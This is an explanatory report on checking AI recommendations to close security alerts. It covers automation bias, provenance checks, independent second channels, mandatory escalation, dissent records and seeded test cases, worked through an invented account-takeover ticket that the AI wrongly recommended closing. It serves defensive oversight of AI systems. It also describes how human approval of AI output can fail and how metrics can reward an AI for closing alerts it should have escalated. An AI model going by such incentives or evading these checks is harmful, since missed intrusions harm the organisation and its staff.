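# Checking AI recommendations in security review: second channels, provenance checks and recorded dissent

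## How AI came to recommend which security alerts to close

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for signs of attack and decides how to respond. AI systems now do part of this work. They read alerts from security software, gather evidence about each one, and recommend that a person either close it as harmless or pass it to someone who can act on it. Some also close alerts themselves. A wrong recommendation can leave an intruder inside a network with nobody looking for them, so organisations that use these systems need review procedures that specify what someone must check, and against what evidence, before a recommendation takes effect.

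### Alerts, tickets and what happens to them

Hubbard (2026) explains in *The Augmented Analyst* that every SOC has the same core tasks: collecting data, detecting threats, sorting the resulting alerts (called triage), investigating the ones that matter and responding to the real ones. An alert is a message that detection software produces when activity matches a rule or looks unusual, such as a login from a country where the employee has never worked or a laptop contacting an internet address with a bad reputation.

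Each alert gets a ticket, a case record in which an analyst writes down the evidence and the decision. An analyst who decides that the alert needs no further action closes it, files a short report and takes the next ticket. The analyst can instead escalate the case to a person or team with more authority, skill or time. Many SOCs arrange their staff in tiers for this purpose. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

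Analysts spend most of their time on a ticket collecting facts, and only a small fraction judging whether the alert is an intrusion or a harmless event that tripped a rule. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a large university's security operations centre (SOC), where two of the researchers worked as analysts. When an alert concerns a suspicious outside address, the analyst looks the address up in several threat intelligence services, which keep records of known malicious sites. They then search the SIEM (security information and event management system, the central store of logs) to find which machine inside the university contacted that address. A third tool matches the machine's temporary network address to a hardware address and a name, and a fourth links the device to a person. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before,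 and each tool has its own login and query format, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

### Too many alerts, few of them real

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the enterprise load at more than 3,000 alerts a day. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells AI for SOCs, gives an average of roughly 75 minutes per investigation. Investigating 3,000 alerts at 75 minutes each would take 3,750 hours of work a day, or about 470 eight-hour shifts. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different samples and many alerts need much less than a full investigation.

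No SOC has that many people, so a lot of alerts get no attention. Fuchs reports that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. A survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, covered in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, found that 55% are never investigated or validated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. Analysts who face this stream every day develop alert fatigue. They skim by severity score or write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, and Ndichu and colleagues point out that a capable attacker can exploit the resulting blind spots.

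Better detection software would help less than one might expect because the base rate, the share of alerts that are real threats, is so low. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would include 10 real ones. Even a classifier that flags 99% of real threats and only 1% of harmless alerts would flag about 1,000 harmless alerts along with nearly all of the 10 real ones, so about 99% of its flags would be false. Axelsson described this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, some two decades ago, and it remains a main cause of alert fatigue.

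For at least ten years, researchers have tried to shrink the alert queue with machine learning. Some of their systems filter out alerts that are probably harmless before an analyst sees them, while others rank the remaining alerts or group related ones into a single incident. Researchers have mostly tested these systems outside working SOCs. Only a small subset of the 87 studies at the core of Ndichu and colleagues' review offer evidence from live operations. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, made it possible to automate a different part of the job. Analysts first used them as chat assistants to explain log entries or polish reports. Then came AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools and choose each query based on the result of the last one. The lookups at the university require this kind of work.

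### What AI systems do with an alert, and how many SOCs use them

The university's AI system is set up more cautiously. According to Banstola and colleagues, it retrieves the ticket, runs the same lookups an analyst would, and drafts a report with a verdict and the evidence behind it. Its tools can only read data, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. An analyst decides whether to rely on the draft, closes the ticket and bears the responsibility.

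Other systems go further and close alerts themselves. Microsoft markets its Security Alert Triage Agent as software that "autonomously classifies and resolves alerts as malicious or false alarms", with a written rationale for each decision. The product began with suspicious emails that employees report. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of these reports are false positives, and the agent resolves them automatically so that analysts need not sort through each one. A related feature uses the agent's output to look for similar threats and propose remedies. Analysts review and approve these remedies, but the agent does not need their approval to close emails it judges harmless.

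At the RSA Conference 2026, a large security industry event, Microsoft (2026) extended the agent to alerts about user identities and cloud systems. The company also claimed that its phishing agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". This figure is Microsoft's own, and it does not show how many malicious emails the agent resolved as false alarms.

Two surveys from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, give the broadest picture of how widely security teams use AI, though security vendors sponsored both. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools in their SOC, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% of respondents in 2025 to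 78% in 2026. The 78% figure is probably too high, since all 536 respondents came from organisations that already use AI or plan to, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security. Among the users, 27% called their deployment mature and 7% called it fully autonomous.

Companies that sell AI to SOCs have published figures of their own:

- Prophet Security found AI in the SOC deployed at 40% of respondents' organisations, with another 56% evaluating or piloting it.
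- Dropzone AI found 39% using AI in full production and, on a separate question, 39% using it for autonomous investigations, as ITPro reported.
- Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026) surveyed 450 SOC leaders and found 35% using AI for triage.
- Darktrace found generative AI playing a role in 77% of security stacks but only 14% of security professionals allowing AI to act independently, in a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance published.

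The questions differ and the vendors have an interest in the answers, but the figures for AI as a settled part of the work are all between 35% and 40%, close to Crowley's 36%. The figures for AI acting alone are far lower. Together, these results suggest that most SOCs use AI somewhere, perhaps a third or somewhat more have built it into how they handle alerts, and a minority let it act alone.

Opinions about whether AI should decide depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. Torq reports that 97% of security leaders are confident AI can handle triage. When Bromiley's survey asked practitioners about AI decisions with no human involved, 37% were confident in alert triage and 30% in confirming that a threat is real.

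### Why a wrong closure is harder to notice than a wrong escalation

An AI recommendation can be wrong in two directions. A false escalation presents a harmless event as a possible threat. It wastes time, and enough of them will bring back the fatigue that AI was supposed to relieve. But the case goes to a Tier 2 analyst, who looks at the evidence, sees that the event was harmless and sends it back. The SOC can count these mistakes and tune the system to make fewer of them.

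A false closure is a real threat closed as harmless. It takes the ticket out of the queue, and normally nobody has a reason to reopen it. The SOC learns of the mistake only if the attacker sets off another alert, someone audits old closures, or the damage becomes obvious, and by then the attacker may have had access for weeks.

This skews what a SOC knows about its own AI. Bromiley reports that about two-thirds of practitioners said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, with 9% saying it had happened more than 20 times, while 32% said it had never happened. Respondents could only count the mistakes they had found. Some of that 32% may have an excellent tool, but others may have one that mostly erred by closing real alerts that nobody caught.

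The usual performance measures do little to reveal missed threats. In the same survey, 45% of respondents track the time and cost that AI saves and 41% track the reduction in false-positive alerts, but only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. A system can improve on the first two measures by closing more alerts, including some it should have escalated. Overall accuracy is no better a guide when very few alerts are linked to attacks. In the SOC where one alert in 10,000 was linked to an attack, a system that closed every alert unread would be 99.99% accurate and miss every attack.

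A serious argument for these recommendations starts from the alerts that nobody opens, which are in effect closed without investigation. By the estimates above, these make up about half of all alerts in many organisations. If an AI system looks at them and catches even some of the threats among them, the SOC is better off than before. This argument is strongest for alerts that no person would have reached, and much weaker where the AI's verdict replaces or influences the judgement of an analyst who would otherwise have done the work.

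### Automation bias and the meaning of approval

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each closure, but how well this works depends on how people behave when a machine has already offered an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Research on older automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks found that people both act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

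Both forms have a counterpart in a SOC, and either can lead to a false closure. A reviewer acts on wrong advice when the AI recommends closing a ticket despite evidence of an attack in the log, and the reviewer closes it. A reviewer overlooks what the system did not flag when the AI's summary omits a second suspicious login and the reviewer, working from the summary, never searches for one.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Annotation is very different from security work, and the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The finding about effort is still worrying for SOCs, because agreeing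 with a recommended closure may take one click while disagreeing means going back through the logs. A low base rate plausibly makes the problem worse, because an analyst who approves closures all week will find nearly all of them correct and get little practice at catching the exceptions.

Human approval therefore does not show that anyone checked the AI's recommendation. One analyst might approve it because the AI's summary seems sensible, while another might first rerun the log search and phone the account's owner. The ticket can show the same approval in both cases, but only the second analyst had a real chance of finding an error. Checking also takes skill, and Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". A SOC can demand only so much checking, because an AI system is pointless if verifying its work takes longer than doing the work by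 hand, as Banstola and colleagues note.

A review procedure deals with this by stating what the reviewer must do and in which cases. Four components recur in these procedures. A second channel is a way to confirm a finding without using the data, tools, model or contact details it relied on, such as calling an employee on the number in the staff directory instead of the one in the suspicious email. In a provenance check, the reviewer traces each claim in the recommendation to the original record and confirms that the record supports it. A mandatory escalation rule sets out in advance which cases must go to someone more senior, regardless of what the AI recommends or the reviewer thinks. A dissent record is a lasting entry that states who disagreed with a decision, on what evidence, and how the decision-maker responded.

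## The review procedure, step by step

The procedure combines these components in seven steps. The reviewer (1) writes down a verdict before seeing the AI's (the blind first judgment), (2) checks the provenance of the AI's claims, (3) applies the mandatory escalation rules, (4) confirms the key fact through a second channel, (5) decides, and (6) records any dissent. Later, the SOC (7) reviews closed cases by re-examining a sample and planting known threats in the queue to see whether anyone catches them.

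The procedure combines practices that organisations have documented separately, and no published standard appears to cover all of it. The closest is the Cyber AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a part on using AI for cyber defence. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026, and its catalogue entry for *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft in August 2026. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the draft's main points on oversight are that organisations should name a human owner for an AI system's actions, define who approves AI-assisted defence, and have a person review AI-generated risk content before decisions. These points establish who is responsible for a check, but an analyst handling an alert would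 also need to know what to examine.

More detailed guidance exists for individual steps. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to handling security incidents, covers escalating incidents, comparing several sources and protecting records. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain rules for confirming identity over a separate channel, and Microsoft's *How To* page on investigating identity risk explains how to look into a suspicious login. The blind first judgment, the dissent record and the seeded test cases draw more on research and practice in other fields.

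No SOC has the staff to run all seven steps on thousands of alerts a day. It has to reserve the full procedure for closures where a mistake would do serious harm, and use a shorter version, or only the later sampling, for the rest.

### An example ticket

This example ticket is invented, but real attackers have used the trick in it. Ruth Pell works in payroll at a manufacturer in Manchester. At 07:42 on a Tuesday, someone logs in to her account from Lisbon with the correct password and second factor (an extra proof of identity, such as a code on a phone). The device is not registered with the company. Pell last logged in at 17:36 the evening before, from her office laptop, so she had time to fly to Lisbon.

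The company's AI system emails her to ask whether she is travelling. At 07:58 a reply arrives: "Yes, in Lisbon until Friday." The AI then recommends closing the alert as harmless. It gives three reasons: the user confirmed travel, the password and second factor were correct, and the Lisbon internet address has no history of abuse.

The reply came from the account the alert was about, so anyone who had taken over the account could have read the question and answered it. A reviewer in a hurry would probably still approve the closure, because each of these statements looks reasonable.

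### Step 1: Blind first judgment

The reviewer starts with the alert and the basic evidence, without the AI's verdict, summary or confidence score. They write down "close" or "escalate", roughly how sure they are, and the main reason. The ticketing system then locks the entry and shows the AI's recommendation.

Having reviewers lock in their own verdict before they see the AI's is meant to reduce automation bias. A reviewer who first reads "harmless, user confirmed travel" will tend to look for reasons to agree. If they have already written "escalate", they have to explain why they changed their mind. The locked entries also let the SOC measure how often reviewers switch to the AI's answer and how often their original answer was right.

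If the AI chooses which log entries the reviewer sees, it shapes the reviewer's judgment even when its verdict is hidden. It is safer to have ordinary software run the same lookups for every alert of a given type. For logins, Microsoft suggests comparing the event with the user's past activity by application, device, location, internet address and user agent (the text a browser or app sends to identify itself), and looking for other risky activity. Microsoft treats a large download of files from a new location as a strong sign of compromise.

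In Pell's case, the reviewer opens the ticket at 09:05, sees a new country and an unregistered device, and knows that Pell has access to payroll. At 09:09 the reviewer writes, "Escalate, about 60% sure."

The step adds a few minutes per ticket, which offsets some of the time the AI saved. It may also require changes to the software. For example, the university's AI system delivers its verdict and evidence in a single draft report, so a blind judgment would require splitting the report in two.

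### Step 2: Provenance check

The reviewer now reads the recommendation and breaks it into separate claims. For each claim that the verdict depends on, they open the original record, rather than the AI's quotation or summary of it, and ask four questions:

1. Does the cited record exist? Language models sometimes produce a convincing reference to something that is not there.
2. Does it concern this machine, this person and this time? Temporary network addresses pass from one device to another, so the right address at the wrong hour can point to the wrong laptop.
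3. Could the suspected attacker have written it? Someone who controls an account can send its emails, and someone who controls a laptop can often alter the logs stored on it.
4. Does it support the conclusion? A useful test is whether the record would look any different if the alert were a real attack.

The first question catches invented citations, and the second catches mix-ups between two employees. The third and fourth catch records that are genuine and correctly quoted but do not justify closing the ticket. Opening the original record also helps because text in logs can mislead a language model, and the reviewer may notice the text that misled it.

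The travel reply in Pell's ticket passes the first two questions because the message exists, came from her account and has the right date. It fails the third because it was sent 16 minutes after the suspicious login, so whoever logged in could have written it. It therefore also fails the fourth, since the same reply could have arrived whether the person in Lisbon was Pell or an attacker.

The correct second factor is weaker evidence than it seems. In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, a fake login page passes the victim's password and code to the real service and keeps the session cookie, a small piece of data the service uses to recognize a user who has already logged in. An attacker with that cookie looks like a user who passed every check. The internet address's clean history shows only that nobody has reported it.

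Reviewers should also watch for AI systems that cite each other. Microsoft says its identity software sometimes automatically dismisses a risk and attaches the label "AI confirmed sign-in safe", for instance after the user completes a second-factor prompt. If another AI system cites that label as a reason to close a ticket, it is relying on an automated verdict, and the reviewer still needs to find the evidence behind it.

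The check is quicker if the SOC has prepared for it, for example by requiring the AI to attach a link or record number to every claim and treating any claim without one as unsupported. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring logs to a relatively small number of log servers, which keeps a copy where an attacker who controls only the original machine can't easily reach it. They also advise preserving the integrity and provenance of incident data, though they note that the formal chain-of-custody procedures a court would expect might not be used for every incident.

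Pell's reviewer spends about eight minutes on this step. They also try to search the mailbox log for deleted messages or new rules for incoming mail, but the search returns an error.

### Step 3: Mandatory escalation rules

Escalation rules need to be mandatory because an analyst with forty tickets waiting can nearly always find a reason why the current one is fine. They also give some protection when the AI and the reviewer make the same mistake.

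Nelson and colleagues say that triage and escalation should rest on a set of risk factors, and their examples include how critical the affected asset is, what the incident does to operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, and how recoverable the damage is. They distinguish escalation, which generally means more resources or time, from elevation, which brings in higher management. A mandatory rule can call for either. Five conditions cover most of what a SOC needs:

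- The alert involves a critical system or account. The SOC keeps the list, which might include payroll, administrators' accounts and the servers that control logins for the whole company.
- Evidence is missing or unreachable. A failed log search, a laptop that is offline or an employee who does not answer is a reason to escalate, and nobody may count it as "no sign of an attack".
- A disagreement remains unresolved, whether between two analysts or between the reviewer and the AI.
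- A mistake could have irreversible consequences, such as a payment leaving the company or the loss of the only backup.
- The time limit has expired without a decision. An undecided ticket can give an attacker as much time as a wrongly closed one.

Ordinary software can check the first and last conditions without any judgment, and it should do so even for alerts the AI closes by itself.

A SOC might also want to escalate alerts whenever the AI is unsure. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes such a rule and simulates it on public network records, without human analysts. The system escalates any alert whose estimated probability of being an attack is above a threshold based on how serious each type of error is. A safety override also escalates highly uncertain alerts, even if they fall below the threshold. However, the paper sets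 the threshold at about 9% and defines high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every highly uncertain alert is already above the threshold and the override can never change a decision. A SOC that writes its own rules should confirm that each rule would escalate at least some cases that would otherwise be closed.

Pell's ticket meets four of the five conditions, and any one would have been enough. She can edit the bank details used to pay salaries, the mailbox log is unavailable, the reviewer and the AI disagree, and a pay run at noon could send money to an attacker. The remaining condition is not met because this SOC's time limit, two hours from the alert, has not expired. At 09:18 the ticket goes to a Tier 2 analyst.

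Escalation also lets the SOC limit the damage before it reaches a conclusion. If an attacker may be able to impersonate the user, Microsoft advises either resetting the password with a fresh second-factor check, or blocking the user and revoking the tokens that keep existing sessions open. The Tier 2 analyst blocks Pell's account at 09:20.

These rules cause more false escalations. A company that calls half its systems critical will flood its Tier 2 analysts, who will then start to skim as Tier 1 analysts do. The list has to be short enough for someone to investigate everything on it properly.

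### Step 4: Second channel

The reviewer, or the analyst who has taken over the case, identifies the fact the decision depends on and checks it through a second channel. For Pell's ticket, that fact is whether she is in Lisbon and made the login herself. This step is meant to catch evidence that is false at its source, which rereading the same records will not reveal.

A second channel is useful only if it could give a different answer from the first. Four questions test for that:

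- Data: do the finding and the confirmation rest on the same log, mailbox or database?
- Tool: does the same software collect or display both?
- Model: did the same AI model produce both? Two products from different companies may run on one model.
- Contact details: did the phone number or address come from the suspicious message, or from a profile that someone using the account can edit?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, a single fault or attacker could make both the finding and the confirmation wrong. The analyst should look for another channel and, if there is none, write down what the two have in common and treat the fact as unconfirmed.

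#### What NIST's rules for logins add

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its identity guidelines, deals with a similar problem. In out-of-band authentication, a service checks that the person logging in is the account's owner by reaching their device over a secondary channel, separate from the one used for the login. The rules were written for login systems, but several also apply to alert reviews.

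The two channels may end at the same device, as long as the device does not leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. By that standard, a call to Pell's mobile could count even if she also reads her work email on it. A call through an office chat app would not, because the attacker may be signed in to the app as her. NIST does not allow email as a channel for this purpose.

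NIST treats setting or changing a registered phone number as adding a new means of authentication, with its own checks. Before a service sends a code by phone, it should consider warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card, a new device, or a number that has moved to another carrier. An analyst can check for the same signs before phoning an employee.

NIST has also dropped a method in which users compared two codes and tapped "approve". Users could approve without comparing the codes, and attackers had been sending repeated requests until the user approved one to make them stop. The user must now transfer the code from one channel to the other, which shows that they are taking part. A phone call has a similar weakness if the analyst asks, "You're in Lisbon, aren't you?", because a busy employee may say yes to end the call. It is better to ask, "Where are you at the moment, and when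 did you last log in?", because the employee then has to supply the facts. NIST also treats a login confirmed this way as invalid unless it is completed within 10 minutes. No single limit suits every alert, but a confirmation from yesterday is weak evidence about a login today.

#### Why the account's own channels are unsafe

In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported on attacks against several energy companies that Microsoft had described. The attackers stole login sessions with adversary-in-the-middle pages and created a rule in a victim's mailbox that deleted all incoming email. They then sent more than 600 phishing emails to the victim's contacts. When some recipients wrote back to ask whether the message was genuine, their questions reached the attackers, who replied from the victim's mailbox, possibly to assure them that it was, and deleted the correspondence.

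Microsoft adds that attackers can register their own mobile number to receive login codes, which lets them back in after a password reset. Elsewhere, it lists the phone number and secondary email address among the account settings an attacker may have changed. Its *How To* page tells investigators to contact the user but warns that email and Teams, Microsoft's chat service, might be compromised.

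Some companies have automated the question. Dropbox's *Meet Securitybot* describes a chat bot that messages an employee soon after an alert, asks whether they performed the action, and stores the answer for the security team. A "no" alerts the team at once. Each answer also requires a second factor, so that an attacker who had taken over the employee's chat account could not answer for them. This is much better than accepting a bare reply, and it may be enough for routine alerts. But it fails if the attacker has also captured or replaced the second factor, as the attackers Microsoft describes try to do.

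#### Matching channels to alerts

The table applies the independence test to some common alerts.

| Alert | Confirmation that fails the test | Suitable second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual login | A reply by email or chat from the same account | A call to the number in the personnel file; travel bookings |
| Suspicious email from a supplier | A reply to the email, or a call to the number in its signature | A call to a number from an earlier contract |
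| Malware warning on a laptop | Another scan by the same software on the same laptop | Network records from separate equipment; an examination of the disk on another machine |
| Contact with a suspicious internet address | A second AI summary of the same log | Records from the device itself, compared with the firewall's; an outside security provider that sees other customers' traffic |
| New administrator rights | A note left by the account that granted them | An approved request in a separate system, confirmed by phone with the person who approved it |
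| Large download by an employee | An explanation from the employee | The employee's manager; the records of the project that supposedly needed the files |

The last row is different because the employee may be the threat. Phoning them would show that they control the account, but not that the download was legitimate.

For Pell, the analyst first checks the travel-booking system. Microsoft suggests keeping a database of known travellers for this purpose. The system shows no trip to Lisbon under her name, which is suspicious but not conclusive, because she could be there on holiday. The analyst then takes her mobile number from the personnel file, which only the personnel department can edit. The number has not changed in two years. The analyst calls at 09:24 and asks where she is. Pell says she is at home in Manchester, last logged in on Monday evening, and has never seen an email asking about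 travel.

Contacting the employee is usually the slowest step. Dropbox calls it one of the hardest and most time-consuming parts of security monitoring, and says that even after contacting many employees, its team had no time to follow up on some alerts. People are asleep, in meetings or annoyed at being asked again. Yet Microsoft recommends contacting the user even about a login that most likely came from an employee's own phone through a VPN, a service that hides the user's real internet address. Few SOCs could do that for every such login, so teams mostly have to reserve the second channel for cases where the provenance check leaves a real doubt or an escalation rule applies.

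### Step 5: Decision

A named person now decides whether to close the case, treat it as an incident, or keep it open until a stated time while someone obtains missing evidence. They write down the evidence they relied on and anything they could not establish. If a mandatory rule has applied, the more senior person decides.

To justify closing a case, the analyst should point to at least one piece of evidence that an attack would probably not have produced. It is not enough that nothing worse has turned up. If Pell had answered the call from Lisbon and described the login correctly, that would have met the standard. Similarly, Microsoft accepts confirmation that the user recently went to the place in a travel alert as grounds for marking the alert safe.

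The label a reviewer chooses when closing an alert can also affect later alerts. In Microsoft's software, an administrator who marks a login "confirmed safe" is reporting a false positive, and the software should stop treating similar logins as risky. "Dismiss" is for unusual activity that had a harmless cause, such as a planned security test, and the software keeps treating similar logins as risky. Wrongly marking an attacker's login "confirmed safe" could therefore make the attacker's next login less likely to raise an alert.

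At 09:30 the Tier 2 analyst marks Pell's account as compromised. Changing the password would not be enough. In the energy case, Microsoft advised customers to revoke session cookies, undo the attacker's changes to second-factor settings and delete suspicious mailbox rules. The analyst also checks for changes to bank details before the pay run and looks for other accounts that have logged in from the same address. Nelson and colleagues warn that if the search beyond the known targets is superficial, an incident can continue elsewhere unnoticed.

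Writing the decision down takes a minute or two. The bigger drawback is that some tickets stay open longer, because the analyst has to find a positive reason to close them.

### Step 6: Dissent record

Anyone involved in the case who disagrees with a decision can add an entry to the ticket at the time, before the outcome is known. The entry says what they would do instead. The person who made the decision must reply, and neither can later edit or delete the other's words.

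In Pell's case, the shift lead objects at 09:22 to blocking the account. The lead points out that Pell visits a supplier in Lisbon twice a year, that the login passed the second factor, and that blocking a payroll officer could delay everyone's wages. The lead might well have been right. After the phone call, the Tier 2 analyst replies that Pell is in Manchester and that a colleague can complete the pay run.

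The record is more valuable when a senior analyst overrules the first reviewer. If a senior analyst had closed this ticket over the first reviewer's objection, a file without a dissent record would show a closed case with an approval, and a later investigator couldn't tell that someone had noticed the problem with the travel reply. The SOC needs separate rules for handling objections once they are on file.

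Disagreements between the reviewer and the AI need no extra writing, because the locked first judgment already records them. Recording other disagreements takes a few minutes and causes some awkwardness between colleagues. The entries may also name employees who turn out to be innocent. Nelson and colleagues note that incident records can contain such sensitive information, and recommend protecting the records' integrity and restricting access to authorised staff.

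### Step 7: Later review of closed cases

The first six steps miss some real threats, and many alerts never go through all six. The SOC therefore rechecks closed cases in two ways.

The first step is to draw a random sample of cases, including alerts the AI closed without human involvement. An analyst who did not work on the original case repeats the blind judgment and the provenance check, and uses a second channel if doubt remains. The sample has to be random because a convincing false closure looks like any other closure. If reviewers choose the cases that seem odd, they will miss the ones where the AI's explanation was most convincing.

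Random samples can miss mistakes when real threats are rare. A SOC could re-examine hundreds of closures and find no mistakes, either because there are none or because the sample was too small to include one. Seeded test cases help with this. The SOC places a known threat in the queue, such as a simulated account takeover on a test account, and checks whether the AI and the reviewers catch it. Because the SOC knows the right answer, it can count every miss. Nelson and colleagues advise tuning monitoring tools until false positives and false negatives reach acceptable levels, and a SOC cannot do this for false negatives without some way to count them.

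Seeded cases can also mislead. If they resemble each other, analysts learn to spot them and the measured miss rate will be too low. The results apply only to the kinds of attack that somebody thought to simulate. One person has to know which cases are tests, so that nobody shuts down a real system in response to a simulated attack.

Reviewers have to check a closure while the evidence still exists. Microsoft keeps up to 30 days of data in its risky logins report and up to 90 days in its risk detections report. A SOC that samples its closures once a quarter would need to save copies of the login records before they expire, or its reviewers would have only the AI's summary to check.

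A confirmed mistake is also a reason to look for others like it. After the Pell incident, the SOC searches the past 30 days for closures where the AI relied on a confirmation from the account under suspicion. It finds eleven and phones each employee. It also changes the AI system's instructions so that replies from a suspect account no longer count as confirmation, and builds a seeded test case from the ticket to check whether the change works.

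This step uses skilled analysts on tickets that are nearly all harmless, while new alerts keep arriving. That makes it the easiest step to postpone, but without it the SOC has little idea how many threats its other steps miss.

### The completed record

Nelson and colleagues recommend tracking each incident with a summary, the related signs of compromise, the status and expected time frame of each assigned action, and the next steps. Pell's record also includes the results of the review, which involved two analysts, the shift lead and Pell. The review took 25 minutes from opening the ticket to the decision, while approving the AI's recommendation would have taken a few seconds.

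| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Alert | Tuesday 07:42. Login to R. Pell's account from Lisbon, unregistered device. |
| AI recommendation | 08:01. Close as harmless: user confirmed travel; password and second factor correct; no history of abuse for the address. |
| Blind first judgment | 09:09, Tier 1 analyst. Escalate, about 60% sure: new country, unregistered device, payroll access. |
| Provenance check | Travel reply: genuine record, but sent from the suspect account 16 minutes after the login. Second factor: correct, but a stolen session would look the same. Address history: weak evidence. Mailbox log: search failed. |
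| Escalation rules met | 09:18. Critical system; missing evidence; unresolved disagreement; irreversible consequences (noon pay run). |
| Temporary measure | 09:20, Tier 2 analyst. Account blocked. |
| Dissent | 09:22, shift lead. Would leave the account open: regular visits to Lisbon, correct second factor, risk to the pay run. |
| Second channel | No trip in the booking system. 09:24, call to the number in the personnel file, unchanged for two years: Pell is in Manchester and did not log in. Independence test: no shared data, tool, model or contact details. |
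| Decision | 09:30, Tier 2 analyst. Account compromised. Not established: how the attacker got in. |
| Reply to dissent | 09:32, Tier 2 analyst. Call rules out travel; a colleague will complete the pay run. |
| Actions | Revoke sessions and reset password: done 09:35. Check second-factor settings and mailbox rules: by 10:30. Check changes to bank details: by 11:30. Search for other logins from the address: by 12:00. |
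| Later review | Search 30 days of closures for confirmations from suspect accounts: by Friday. Build a seeded test case from this ticket: next month. |

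## When a second check is worth making

Pell found an intruder in a 25-minute review. On nearly any other ticket, the same review would only have confirmed that the event was harmless. A second check can be any fresh examination of an alert that the AI recommends closing, whether by a person, by another AI system or through a phone call. Whether it is worth making depends on how likely the AI's recommendation is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the mistake, how much time and money the check takes, and how much harm a missed attack would do.

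### One year in an invented SOC

Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a year, of which 100 are real threats. Its AI misses 5% of the real threats and wrongly escalates 5% of the harmless alerts.

| | Real threats | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| AI closes | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Five of the 94,910 closures are false, or about 1 in 19,000. Even if the AI missed half of all real threats instead of 5%, 99.95% of its closures would still be correct.

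Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that the rarity of attacks makes the absence of an alarm look reliable. In his hypothetical small installation, intruders caused only 20 of a million daily log records, so when a detector raised no alarm, it was almost always right, however many intrusions it missed. Axelsson called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions and called for future work to measure them.

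*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a real SOC, which protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It linked about 0.01% of them to successful attacks. The invented SOC's base rate of 0.1% is ten times as high, so closing an alert there is riskier.

The invented SOC is also simplified in having one alert per threat. Only 11 successful attacks took place in the period that Yang and colleagues studied, yet 0.01% of 115 million alerts is more than 11,000. One attacker, who broke in through a badly configured database and used the server to scan other machines, set off more than 1,000 alerts. An AI system could wrongly close many of those and still catch the attack through one of the others. But four of the 11 attacks could not be detected from the network alerts,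 so rechecking those alerts would not have found them.

### How many mistakes the second check catches

Let m1 be the share of real threats that the AI misses and m2 the share that the second check would miss if it examined all of them. In the invented SOC, m1 is 5%. Suppose m2 is 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. The check would then cut false closures from five a year to one every two years.

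Independence means that knowing the AI missed a threat tells you nothing about whether the second check will miss it too. That is a lot to assume, because an attack that leaves few traces in the logs is hard for anyone to spot. To allow for correlated errors, the calculation needs another number, the correlation coefficient φ (phi). It is 0 if the two checkers' misses are independent and positive if they fall on the same threats more often than chance would produce. The share of threats that both miss is then:

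P(both miss) = m1·m2 + φ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The first term is the rate of joint misses expected by chance alone. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two kinds of miss, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. Since φ is the rate of joint misses in excess of chance divided by that product, multiplying φ by the product gives the excess.

With φ = 0.5, the calculation is 0.5% + 0.5 × 6.5%, or about 3.8%. The second check now leaves about 3.8 false closures a year instead of 0.5, and catches only about a quarter of the AI's mistakes. The table shows the results for other values of φ, where d is the chance that the check catches a threat the AI missed.

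| φ | False closures left per year | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.69 | 5.0 | 0 |

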